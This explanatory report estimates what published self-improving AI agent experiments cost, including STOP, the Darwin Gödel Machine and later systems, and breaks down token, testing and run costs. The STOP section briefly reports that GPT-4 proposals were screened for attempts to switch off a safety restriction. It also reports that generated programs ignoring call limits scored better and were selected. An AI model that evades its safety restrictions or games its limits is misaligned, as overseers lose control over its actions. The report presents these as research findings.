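# What published self-improving AI experiments cost, and how that compares with frontier training

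## What counts as a self-improving agent experiment, and how is its cost measured?

A self-improving agent experiment is a study in which an AI system proposes changes to itself or its successor, tests them, and builds on the ones it keeps. Researchers call the repeated cycle a self-improvement loop and each round an iteration. The ambition behind this work is recursive self-improvement, which *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes as one AI system designing and building a better one, which then builds a better one again, and so on.

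The idea dates from the 1960s, but most of the experiments are very recent. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026, *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*) searched a preprint archive for the phrase and its close variants and found 173 papers up to mid-October 2026, 106 of them posted since 1 September. In 114 of the 173, researchers had run a self-improvement loop and evaluated the result.

### From tokens to a bill

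A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Its behaviour depends on its weights (also called parameters), billions of numbers that change only during training. Models process and produce text as tokens, each a word or part of one. Many experimenters rent models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another, and pay a list price per million tokens. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for that model, one of the strongest on public sale in late 2026. Cached input, which is text the provider has recently processed and need not process again, costs $0.20 per million tokens.

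On its own, a model can only turn text into more text. To fix a bug, it needs a scaffold (many papers say "harness"), which is ordinary code that opens files, runs tests and passes back the results. The scaffold also prompts the model, gives it tools and manages its memory. An agent is a model together with its scaffold.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed one agent, running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, as it worked on a bug in the astronomy library Astropy. The agent took 31 rounds, each with a reply from the model and an action by the scaffold. It planned in round 1, read a test file and wrote a script to reproduce the bug in round 10, ran tests in round 23, ran tests again and deleted its temporary files in round 28, and wrote a summary of the fix in round 31.

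Most of the expense comes from repeated input, because a model keeps no memory between calls and the scaffold has to resend the whole history every round. As an invented but realistic example, suppose the first prompt is 4,000 tokens long and each round adds 2,000 tokens to the history, 500 written by the model and 1,500 returned by tools. Over 31 rounds, the model writes 15,500 tokens but reads 1,054,000. At Fable 5.2's prices, that costs $9.05 without caching. With caching, it costs $1.33: $0.20 for the 990,000 repeated input tokens, $0.51 for the 64,000 new ones and $0.62 for the output (ignoring any extra charge for storing text in the cache).

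Actual costs are close to this. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard ranks models on a benchmark, or fixed set of test tasks, of 500 real bugs from public code repositories. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked first. It fixed 97% of the bugs and averaged 1.09 million tokens, $1.29 and just under ten minutes per bug.

A self-improvement loop multiplies that cost because it has to test each changed agent on many tasks to find out whether the change helped. Testing one version on all 500 bugs at $1.29 each costs $645, so testing fifty versions would cost about $32,000. This evaluation cost doesn't include the cost of writing the changes.

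Costs estimated from published call counts have a wide margin of error. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on the 500 bugs. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same bug. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 also used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. Which item costs the most depends on token prices. For Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest expense at every stage of the work, although an output token cost about 80 times as much as a cached one. At Fable 5.2's prices that ratio is 200, and cached input is the smallest expense in the invented example.

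### What the loop changes

Self-improvement experiments differ in what carries over from one iteration to the next. It can be the scaffold, a body of research findings, or the model's weights.

In a scaffold loop, the agent rewrites the code around a frozen model, whose weights do not change during the experiment. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program that prompted GPT-4 to improve other programs, then ran it on its own source code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), a complete coding agent edited its own tools and workflow. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness as the software and configuration that govern how the model runs, and treats learned parameters as part of the model. Under that definition, an agent changes its harness when it adopts a new policy for what to remember, but not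 when it adds entries to a log under fixed rules.

In a research loop, the agent runs AI experiments and writes them up. Code, results and papers accumulate, but the scaffold stays the same across runs, as *SIA* (2026) points out in its survey of earlier systems. This is self-improvement only in an extended sense, because no AI gets better until somebody uses a finding in a later system.

A training loop changes the model's weights. In the basic procedure, which *Evo²* (2026) describes, a model generates solutions to problems, the useful ones are selected using feedback from the tasks, and the model trains on them. Some systems combine weight updates with scaffold changes. *SIA* updates the weights after a round of scaffold changes, and *Evo²* trains a model on the outcomes of its own scaffold edits so that it will propose better ones.

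Only training loops change the model itself, meaning its weights. A new scaffold can give a frozen model better tools, or let it try a task five times and keep the best answer, but the weights stay the same. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that their method "is not full recursive self-improvement".

The case for calling this agent self-improving depends on defining the "self" as the code and the frozen model together, as Zhang and colleagues do. Rewriting that code is a coding task that the agent performs on itself, so an agent that has become better at coding should also be better at the next rewrite. That seems a fair use of the term, though a narrower one than Conitzer's, because the frozen model's abilities still limit what any scaffold can achieve. It also assumes, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, that a higher score on a coding benchmark means greater skill at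 self-modification. Few researchers have tested assumptions of this sort directly. Chen and colleagues found 26 studies claiming that the improvement procedure itself had improved, but only 4 of them ran an earlier and a later version of it from the same starting point on the same budget.

Cost is one reason for leaving a model's weights unchanged. Zhang and colleagues envisioned agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but postponed this because training a large model takes so much computation and would complicate the experiment. Spending $20,000 on a better scaffold is different from spending $20,000 on a better model, so comparing the costs of two experiments is of little use without knowing what each one improved.

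### Units and conversions

Researchers report costs in several units, and each requires a different conversion to dollars and to FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a large training run is usually measured in total FLOP.

| Unit | What it counts | To get dollars | To get FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| API dollars | Payments to a model provider | Already in dollars | Divide by the price to recover tokens, then apply the token rule |
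| Tokens | Text into and out of a model | Multiply fresh input, cached input and output by their separate list prices | 2 × active parameters × tokens when running a model; 6 × parameters × tokens when training one |
| Model calls | Requests to a model | Multiply by average tokens per call, then by price | Same as tokens |
| GPU-hours | One AI chip in use for one hour | Multiply by the hourly rent | Multiply by 3,600, by the chip's peak operations per second, and by the share of that peak achieved |
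| CPU-hours | One ordinary processor core in use for one hour | Multiply by the hourly rent, typically a few cents | Usually small enough to ignore |
| Wall-clock days | Time from start to finish | Multiply by 24, by the number of machines and by the hourly rent of each | Go through GPU-hours |

*ReproBAIT* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools, calculated costs by multiplying logged tokens by list prices and GPU time by a cloud rent of $1.624 an hour. An average attempt cost $21.06, with $10.32 in API fees and $10.74 in GPU rent, which implies about 6.6 GPU-hours. The averages ran from $2.33 to $54.28 depending on the model and the tool. A full pass of *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of real AI research tasks, cost over $300 in API credits plus roughly $360 for time on an A100, an Nvidia chip. In both cases, API fees alone leave out about half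 the cost.

Wall-clock time is the least informative unit because it leaves out the number of machines. *daVinci-Env* (2026), a project that built practice environments for coding agents, used 64 machines for ten days, or 15,360 machine-hours. Its GPU bill was $865,000, about $56 per machine-hour. Using one laptop to call a rented model for ten days would cost almost nothing beyond the API fees.

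The FLOP rules come from counting the arithmetic a model does for each token. Running a finished model, called inference, takes about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or 2 FLOPs. Training does the same calculation, then works backwards to find how each weight should change. The backward step takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one, which brings the total to about 6 FLOPs per active parameter. Both rules count only active parameters because many current models use only part of their weights for each token.

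Suppose the model behind a bug fix has 100 billion active parameters. (Providers of closed models rarely publish this number, so it usually has to be guessed.) Processing 1.09 million tokens would then take 2 × 10¹¹ × 1.09 × 10⁶, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. But this calculation treats every token as new, and cached tokens need little new computation. In the 31-round example, only about 80,000 tokens were new, which reduces the estimate to about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Applying the rule to an agent's total tokens can therefore overstate the computation more than tenfold.

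Changing a model's weights can be inexpensive, because the cost depends on the size of the model and the amount of training text. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 10⁸, or 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. An A100 has a peak speed of about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so at 40% of peak it completes about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour. The job would take a little over nine GPU-hours and cost under $20 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

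### Run cost and project cost

The figure in a paper is usually a run cost, the cost of one complete execution of the loop. For example, Zhang and colleagues give a run cost of roughly $22,000 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Project cost is everything spent to get the published result, including failed runs, repeats, comparison runs and staff. If a loop costs $10,000 to run, and a team runs it and two comparison versions with three seeds each (independent repeats that separate real gains from luck), the team has spent $90,000 before counting anything that went wrong. Someone who only wants to rerun the finished recipe pays $10,000.

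Many groups don't repeat their experiments. Of the 90 studies in Chen and colleagues' census that describe their own system as recursive self-improvement, 66 report a single run of the loop or give no number, and only 20 checked the results of two or more runs. Skipping repeats saves money but leaves it unclear whether the gain would recur. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* reserves the word "self-improvement" for a gain established by a comparison. By that standard, the cost of a self-improvement claim includes the comparison runs.

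The costs reported in *daVinci-Env*, which is not a self-improvement loop, show how much a project's total cost can exceed that of its most visible part. Building the environments cost an estimated $891,000, nearly all for GPUs and $7,000 for CPUs. Having a model attempt the tasks so that the researchers could select the useful ones cost another $576,000, mainly in API fees. The total is about $1.47 million, with no salaries listed.

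Run costs are comparable only when they are measured per the same unit. *h1* (2026), a study of automated theorem proving, warns that published costs in its field "are not uniformly measured". One system's published costs are $294 and $985.67 for whole campaigns, or $0.44 and $1.47 for each of 672 problems. Some of another system's costs are given per problem solved. If a system solves half the problems it attempts, its cost per problem solved is twice its cost per problem attempted.

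The cost figures can help answer whether a self-improvement loop needs the resources of a frontier laboratory, and whether the answer changes when the loop has to improve the model itself. Frontier laboratories are the few companies that train the most capable models, and no university group can match their budgets. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that some researchers hope recursive self-improvement will help contain the rising cost of developing such models. That hope concerns AI systems that direct the training of their successors, whereas much of the published work improves scaffolds around models that somebody else has already paid to train.

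## What did the Self-Taught Optimizer and the Darwin Gödel Machine cost, and why?

One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $22,000. One iteration of the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) probably cost between $100 and $400 at 2023 prices, although nobody has published a dollar figure. In both cases, most of the money went to testing changes rather than writing them.

### How STOP improves its own code

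Zelikman and colleagues built STOP around a short program they call an improver. An improver takes a piece of code, a function that scores the code, and access to a language model. It returns a new version of the code, ideally with a higher score. The researchers wrote the first one, the seed improver, in about twenty lines of Python. It sends GPT-4 the same prompt several times, scores every answer and keeps the best. The prompt contains the current code, the source of the scoring function and a request for a better version.

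In the main experiment, the program had to solve a puzzle known as learning parity with noise. In each instance, it sees 100 labeled strings of ten bits. Each label shows whether the same hidden subset of positions contains an odd or even number of ones, but a few labels are wrong. The program then has to label 20 new strings. The scoring function, called the utility, is the program's average accuracy over 20 such instances, so guessing scores about 50%.

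An improver is itself a piece of code, so an improver can work on it, provided there is some way to score the result. That score is the meta-utility. To calculate it, STOP runs the improver on the parity task five times and averages the utilities of the five programs it produces. (GPT-4's answers vary, so a single run would be a poor guide.) In each iteration, STOP gives the current improver its own source code to improve, with the meta-utility as the scoring function. The output becomes the improver for the next iteration. In symbols:

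I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

Here I_t is the improver after t iterations, û is the meta-utility and L is the language model.

### Where 3,000 calls per iteration come from

The utility costs almost nothing to compute because it runs on an ordinary processor, with a two-second time limit, and makes no calls to a model. The meta-utility is expensive because each evaluation runs an improver five times, and each run calls GPT-4.

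Zelikman and colleagues report about 3,000 GPT-4 calls per iteration in each run. The limits in their published meta-utility code lead to almost the same number. An iteration can evaluate the meta-utility 25 times. Each evaluation runs 5 tests, each test allows 5 requests to the model, and each request can return 5 answers:

25 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125

The numbers match only if every answer counts as a call. Counting requests instead gives 625.

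Very few of these answers propose new improvers. By default, the meta-utility budget is one more than the number of answers an improver may collect, which is enough to score every candidate once. If the same limits apply when an improver works on its own code, it can collect 25 answers, each a candidate for the next improver. Testing them takes up to 3,125 further answers, which would make proposals 0.8% of the total.

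The product is a maximum, and the first iteration should fall well below it. Zelikman and colleagues wrote a seed improver that sends only one batch of prompts. Under these limits, it would propose five candidates, and testing them would take at most 625 answers. So the reported 3,000 may describe later iterations, when the improvers used their whole allowance, or runs with looser limits.

Estimating the dollar cost of the calls requires guessing their length. OpenAI's *Pricing* (2023) listed GPT-4 at $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of prompt and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of answer, and OpenAI's *GPT-4* model page gives the same rates. A prompt in the parity experiment contained under 100 words of instructions, about 50 lines of code for the utility, and the program to improve. If that came to 1,000 tokens, and an answer, with a short idea followed by code, took 500, each answer would cost $0.06 including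 its prompt, and 3,000 of them would cost $180. The estimate falls to about $100 with 500-token prompts and 300-token answers, and rises to $360 with 2,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers.

At $180 per iteration, a run of three iterations costs $540. Zelikman and colleagues averaged their main result over five runs, which would bring the total to $2,700. These are estimates, and the assumed lengths could easily be off by a factor of two.

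Generating proposals without testing them is cheap. In a side experiment to find out how often GPT-4 would try to switch off a safety restriction, the researchers had it write 10,000 improvements to the seed improver. They searched the text for two strings that would indicate an attempt, without running any of the code. The proposals cost $0.06 each, or about $600 in total. The same money would pay for just over three iterations of the loop, which could test about 80 improvers.

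### Why STOP's costs grow so quickly

The paper includes a formula for how the cost of an iteration grows:

O((budget_u + budget_L) × budget_û)

The terms in the inner brackets are how many times an improver may call the utility and the language model, which together determine the cost of using the improver once. The last term is how many times the loop may evaluate the meta-utility. The O means that the cost grows in proportion to the product, ignoring constants such as the five tests per evaluation.

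With the default settings, both factors rise together. If an improver may make ten requests instead of five, it can collect 50 answers rather than 25, so using it costs twice as much. But the loop also tests up to 50 candidates rather than 25, and each test costs twice as much, so the ceiling for an iteration rises from 3,125 answers to 12,500. Zelikman and colleagues list as a limitation that STOP's cost grows substantially faster than the cost of the improver it optimises.

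They justify the cost by arguing that the search happens once and can benefit many later tasks. On the estimate above, a finished improver that uses its full 25 answers costs about $1.50 per use, so one iteration costs as much as 120 uses. That could be worth paying for a widely used tool but not for a single problem.

Selection by score also pushes costs up. Before the researchers strictly enforced the limits on calls, most of the generated programs obeyed them at first, but programs that ignored them scored better, so the loop selected those. Even within the limits, a loop can raise its score by spending more. The researchers tried an improved improver on five other tasks, and it beat the seed on all of them, scoring 75.1% against 21.2% on 3-SAT, a classic logic problem. Judging by its code, it requests up to 15 answers per use under the published limits, while the seed requests 5, so some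 of the gain may come from the extra attempts. That effect looks small on the parity task, where a simple program that used every permitted call scored 64.2%, compared with 61% for the seed.

Switching to a cheaper model was not a workable way to cut costs in 2023. With GPT-3.5, only 3 of 25 runs produced an improvement of at least 3%, and average performance fell over successive iterations. Average performance also fell with Mixtral, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and run).

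### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The parity task suited STOP because scoring its programs took little computation. Zelikman and colleagues avoided standard coding benchmarks, partly because testing each proposed improver on one would have taken too much computation. They expected falling prices to make this feasible eventually, and in 2025 Zhang and colleagues did it with SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real bugs described earlier.

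The Darwin Gödel Machine starts from a simple coding agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It keeps an archive of every agent it has produced that can still edit code. In each iteration, it picks a parent from the archive, and OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one new feature. The parent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adds that feature to its own code to create a new agent. The system then tests the new agent on SWE-bench tasks. The experiment ran for 80 iterations and produced 80 new agents, two at a time.

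The choice of parent is partly random. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working agents already descended directly from it. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has no such children gets a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20% gets about 0.05. Once the better agent has four working children, its weight drops to 0.1. Weak agents therefore still receive some of the budget. This seems to have been worthwhile, because the best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their own parents. A version that always built on the current best agent reached only 39.7%.

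Testing happens in stages to save money. Every new agent first attempts 10 tasks, which shows whether it can still edit code. Those that pass this check attempt 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140, for a total of 200.

The larger samples are needed because scores on small ones are noisy. For an agent that truly solves 40% of tasks, the standard error of its score is about 15 percentage points on 10 tasks, 6 on 60 and 3.5 on 200. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, which cost about four times as much.

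### Rebuilding the $22,000 bill

Zhang and colleagues' run on SWE-bench cost $22,000 and took about two weeks. The first agent solved 20% of the tasks, and the best agent solved 50%. The researchers estimate that testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs $350, or $5.83 per task.

That is more than four times the $1.29 per bug that Vals AI measured for Claude Opus 5 in 2026, even though Opus 5 fixed nearly all of the bugs. The starting agent's design probably contributed to the higher cost. Its editing tool could only display or replace whole files, so the model had to rewrite an entire file to change one line, and output tokens cost more than input tokens.

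Testing all 80 new agents on 60 tasks each would have cost $28,000, at $350 per agent. Testing them all on the full benchmark would have cost about $233,000. The actual cost was lower than either because only about 41 of the agents (51.3%) could still edit code. The other 39 stopped after 10 tasks, and skipping their remaining 50 tasks saved about $11,400.

The researchers also ran two comparison versions at about $10,000 each. In one, the original agent wrote every change, so improvements to the agents never fed back into the process of improving them. The other had no archive and always modified the latest working agent. In both, only 32.5% of the new agents could edit code. The same method gives an estimate for these runs, assuming that they also produced 80 agents and that writing a change costs about as much as solving one SWE-bench task:

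| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Each comparison run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents tested on 60 tasks | 41 | 26 |
| Cost at $350 each | $14,350 | $9,100 |
| Agents stopped after 10 tasks | 39 | 54 |
| Cost at $58 each | $2,275 | $3,150 |
| Writing 80 changes (assumed $5.83 each) | $470 | $470 |
| Estimated total | $17,100 | $12,700 |
| Reported total | About $22,000 | About $10,000 |

The estimate for the comparison runs is about a quarter too high. A likely reason is that broken agents fail quickly and use few tokens. If the 10-task tests of broken agents cost nothing, the estimate drops to about $9,600, close to the reported figure.

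For the main run, the estimate is about $5,000 too low. The table leaves out the 200-task tests, which add about $820 for each agent that qualifies, so six such agents would account for the difference. Zhang and colleagues also confirm that better agents cost more to run, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. Several features the system discovered, such as making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best, multiply the number of model calls. An average cost per working agent a third above the $350 estimate would also account for the difference. Both factors probably contribute, and it should be possible to check because Zhang and colleagues have released all the model output logs from their experiments.

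The cost of writing each change is the weakest assumption in the table, because no published figure covers that part alone. But it has little effect on the result. Even if each change cost five times as much, writing all 80 would come to $2,300, about a tenth of the reported bill.

### What the extra money bought

The comparison runs cost less than half as much as the main run, largely because they were less successful. They produced fewer working agents to test, and their best agents finished at 39% and 23%, so few can have met the 40% threshold for the 200-task test.

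This complicates the comparison, because the three versions had the same number of iterations but different budgets. The full system gained 30 percentage points for $22,000, or about $730 per point. The version in which the original agent wrote every change gained 19 points for $10,000, or about $530 per point. With $22,000, it could have run for more than twice as many iterations. Zhang and colleagues found that this version's gains tapered off quickly, so more money might not have helped it much, and they argue that a method that keeps improving is preferable to one that stalls, even at a higher price. But they did not run it on an equal budget, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the full system's advantage came from self-improvement and how much from extra testing. The archive's cost is easier to justify, since the version without it gained just 3 points for $10,000.

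It is also unclear how much a larger budget would further improve the full system. Sakana AI, which developed the system with the University of British Columbia, says on its web page *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the experiments show more improvement with more computing power. Scores did rise over the 80 iterations, but in the paper Zhang and colleagues treat the effect of a longer run as an open question.

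Like an improver in STOP, a better agent only has to be paid for once and may remain useful when the model changes. The researchers ran the agent that had evolved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Claude 3.7 Sonnet without any further search. It solved 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the starting agent. With o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the scores were 33% and 23%. The agent that evolved on a second benchmark, Polyglot, transferred much less well, scoring only about one point higher than the starting agent when switched to either of the two Claude models. An agent found through a $22,000 search may therefore lose its advantage with the next model release, though it kept it in the most favourable case.

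### A general formula for the cost

The cost of a scaffold loop is roughly:

agents tested × tasks per test × cost per task + agents tested × cost of proposing one change

In STOP, the "agents" are improvers, and a "task" is one attempt at the parity problem, using up to 25 answers from GPT-4. The table applies the formula to STOP and to the Darwin Gödel Machine on both of its benchmarks. The STOP column uses the middle estimate of $0.06 per answer, and the Darwin Gödel Machine columns assume $5.83 for writing each change.

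| | STOP, one iteration | Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents tested | 25 | 80 | 80 |
| Average tasks per test | 5 | About 36 | At most 60 |
| Cost per task | $1.50 | $5.83 | $0.08 |
| Testing | $188 | $16,600 | At most $400 |
| Proposing changes | $1.50 | $470 | $470 |
| Proposals as a share of the total | 0.8% | 3% | Over half |

Testing accounts for most of the cost in the first two columns because writing a change is one coding job, while finding out whether it helped takes dozens. If a proposal costs about as much as one test task, and each agent attempts n tasks on average, proposals make up 1/(n + 1) of the total cost. With 36 tasks per agent, that is under 3%. Later self-rewriting agents, and attempts to test them more cheaply, mostly change the terms in the first half of the formula.

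The exception is Polyglot, a set of shorter programming exercises in several languages, most of which involve writing a single file from scratch. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing an agent on 60 of them costs $5, a seventieth of the SWE-bench figure. They attribute the difference to the complexity of the tasks, but they also ran the Polyglot tests on o3-mini rather than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tasks from that of the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still wrote the changes. With tests this cheap, writing a change could cost as much as testing it, and a whole run probably costs less than $1,000.

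Cheap tests can overstate an agent's improvement when there are few of them. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the score rose from 14% to 38%. On the full benchmark, the agent that had scored 38% got 30.7%, against 14.2% for the starting agent. The gain was almost a third smaller, probably because picking the highest scorer on a small sample favours agents that got lucky on it.

The Polyglot search was cheap enough that the researchers could run it three times, and the final scores averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Three runs on SWE-bench would have cost about $66,000.

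## What have later self-rewriting agents cost?

Reported costs for later systems range from about $15 to about $13,000 per run, all below the Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000. Most of the spread comes from the cost of testing one agent on one task, which varies more than a hundredfold, much more than the number of agents tested.

### Early systems with cheap tests

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had one AI agent, the meta agent, design other agents in code. When a new design produced errors, the meta agent had up to five attempts to fix it. One run of search and evaluation cost about $500 in OpenAI fees on ARC, a set of visual puzzles, and about $300 on reasoning and problem-solving questions. The meta agent never changed, so this was automated design rather than self-improvement.

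In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) let an agent modify its own logic as it ran. Thirty rounds of self-improvement across four sets of questions cost about $15, a twentieth of the cost of the $300 search. They attribute the lower cost to the agent's ability to change direction as soon as it receives feedback. Most of the $15 went on the agent's memory of its history, which grew every round, and they suggest that a better way of forgetting old history would cut the cost further.

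A cheap search can produce an agent that is expensive to use. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) gives the total cost of answering n questions as C₀ + n × C, where C₀ is the cost of designing and testing the agent and C is its cost per question. In the paper's experiments, the designed agents cost more per question than the simple agents the search started with. The best simple agent also gave the same number of correct answers for less money.

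An invented example gives a sense of how long a search can take to pay for itself. Suppose a $300 search raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, and both agents cost one cent per question. The new agent's cost per correct answer, including the search, drops below the old one's only after

300 / (0.01 × 0.75/0.60 − 0.01) = 120,000 questions.

If the new agent costs 1.25 cents or more per question, it won't save people money, but it may still be worth buying if they need the extra accuracy.

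### Coding agents tested on real bugs

Tests on real software cost far more. A run of 15 iterations in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) cost about $7,000 in API fees. In each iteration, the best agent so far looked through the results of earlier versions, chose an improvement and edited its own code. Most of the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for difficult reasoning. Its score on 50 bugs from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53%.

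Robeyns and colleagues list the average cost per test problem for each of the 16 versions, which ranges from $1.58 to $2.70. Each version attempted the 50 bugs, 50 competitive programming problems, and two sets of exercises that the researchers built. If those two sets contained 50 problems each, testing cost about $6,500, which leaves $500 for writing 15 changes, or about $35 per change.

The score that ranked the agents also rewarded lower costs. Accuracy made up half of the score, cost per problem a quarter and speed a quarter. Saving $1 per problem counted as much as gaining five percentage points of accuracy. But the average cost fell only from $1.91 to $1.70. Accuracy on the bugs was also very noisy, at 44%, 27% and 53% in three consecutive versions. In a separate experiment on mathematics and science questions, which o3-mini already answered well by itself, the loop produced little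 improvement.

Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, tried to make agents learn more from each test. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent learns only from its own lineage. In their system, two parents pool their past code changes, failed attempts and logs, and each parent uses the pool to write one new agent. The system favours parents that score well and solve different tasks from their nearest rivals.

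A full run cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench, with 30 iterations and 60 agents, and about $1,500 on Polyglot, with 20 iterations and 40 agents. The published price list accounts for both totals:

| Cost of testing an agent on 60 tasks | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (smaller and cheaper) | $120 | $20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $370 | $60 |

On SWE-bench, the researchers used Haiku for the first 40 agents and Sonnet for the last 20, which comes to $12,200. Using Sonnet for all 60 would have cost $22,200, or $10,000 more. On Polyglot, they used each model for 20 agents, which comes to $1,600. The $13,000 probably doesn't cover everything, because the two best agents also attempted all 500 bugs, at roughly $3,100 per agent by the same price list.

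The best agent solved 71.0% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent, but some of that gain may come from the switch to a stronger model. For a better comparison, Weng and colleagues ran a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with the same models, the same number of agents and a similar budget, and it reached 56.7%. But the two scores appear to come from samples of different sizes. A score of 56.7% is possible with 60 tasks (34 solved) but not with 500, and 71.0% is possible with 500 tasks (355 solved) but not with 60. A score based on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, which makes the 14-point lead less certain.

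### Systems that report tokens

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on agents that are better at coding also being better at rewriting themselves. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, wanted a loop that would also work on tasks other than coding. They combined a task agent, which does the job, with a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself, in one program. In the main experiment, the task agent predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers and wrote reward functions, which are programs that score a simulated robot's behaviour while it learns to walk.

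Zhang, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 100 iterations used 33 million tokens for self-modification and 0.506 million per iteration for testing, or 83.6 million in total. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, handled the self-modification and the robot task, for 33.6 million tokens. GPT-4o, at $2.50 and $10, handled the other 50 million by reviewing papers. The split between input and output isn't part of the estimate, so the dollar cost is a range:

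| | Almost all input | 10% output | All output (an impossible ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 33.6 million tokens | $101 | $141 | $504 |
| GPT-4o, 50 million tokens | $125 | $163 | $500 |
| Total | $226 | $304 | $1,004 |

A run therefore probably cost between $225 and $305, and caching would have reduced that. The testing figure may be too low, because it implies about 5,000 tokens per paper, which seems too few for the full text of a conference paper. If the reviews used four times as many tokens, the low estimate would rise to about $600. The total also excludes computing time for training the robot, which might have to be trained up to six times for each agent.

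At this price, the researchers could afford to run each method five times. The main comparison of five methods took 25 runs, or roughly $5,700 to $7,600 if every method cost the same. That is about half the price of a single Group-Evolving Agents run on SWE-bench. The median accuracy on paper review was 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 75%. The starting agent scored zero only because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so a more useful baseline is a hand-built reviewer from earlier work, which scored 63%.

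*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) improves AI graders along with the agents they grade, such as a paper reviewer and a paper writer. The search runs in stages, and the grader stays fixed during each one. At the end of a stage, a new grader can replace the current one if it does better on a set of examples with known answers. After a replacement, the system discards every score that depended on the old grader.

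They report costs in "blended" tokens, counting each output token as five input tokens because output costs about five times as much. Multiplying blended tokens by the input price gives a rough dollar figure. With GPT-5.5, at $5 per million input tokens, finding the best paper writer took 221.8 million blended tokens, or about $1,100. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of this writer's papers on average. A search with a fixed grader found its best writer after 42.5 million blended tokens, or about $210, and the panel accepted 21.8% of that writer's papers.

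The most expensive experiment used GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software engineering tasks:

| Blended tokens, in millions | Until the best agent appeared | Full run |
|---|---|---|
| Writing changes | 55.5 | 107.3 |
| Tests that guide the changes | 446.1 | 821.4 |
| Tests that rank the agents | 85.6 | 1,948.2 |
| Total | 587.2 | 2,876.8 |

At the input prices of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, $5 to $8 per million tokens, the full run would cost between $14,400 and $23,000. This ignores caching discounts, which can be large for agents that reread a long history. The system had written its best agent after a fifth of the total tokens, which would cost between $2,900 and $4,700. That figure understates the cost of finding the agent, because the system needed further tests to establish that it was the best. Writing changes accounted for 4% of the full run.

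On the 28 tasks held back from the search, the best agent passed 82.1%. The best agent from a fixed-grader search that used 2,533 million tokens passed 75.0%, a difference of only two tasks. Without any search, GPT-6 Astra passed 68.8% at the same low reasoning effort and 83.0% at high effort.

Iacob and colleagues also tested a cheaper model in the paper-reviewing search. They kept GPT-5.5 for writing changes but ran the agents under test on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which costs a tenth as much per input token. The cost of finding the best reviewer fell about thirteenfold, from roughly $120 to $9, and accuracy stayed nearly the same. Testing made up about 80% of the original cost, so the lower price alone would cut the total to 28%, a factor of about 3.6. The other factor of 3.6 arose because the search reached its best reviewer after fewer tokens, which might not happen again.

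The robot task allows a more direct comparison between systems. Iacob and colleagues estimate that the Claude tokens in the Hyperagents run would cost about $104 at list price. Their own runs, which used Nemotron 3 Ultra throughout, produced similar results for $24 to $27 each, despite using more tokens.

### AIDE², a loop without a published total

Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, has published the most thorough test of a scaffold loop on AI research tasks, but did not report its cost. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two nested loops.

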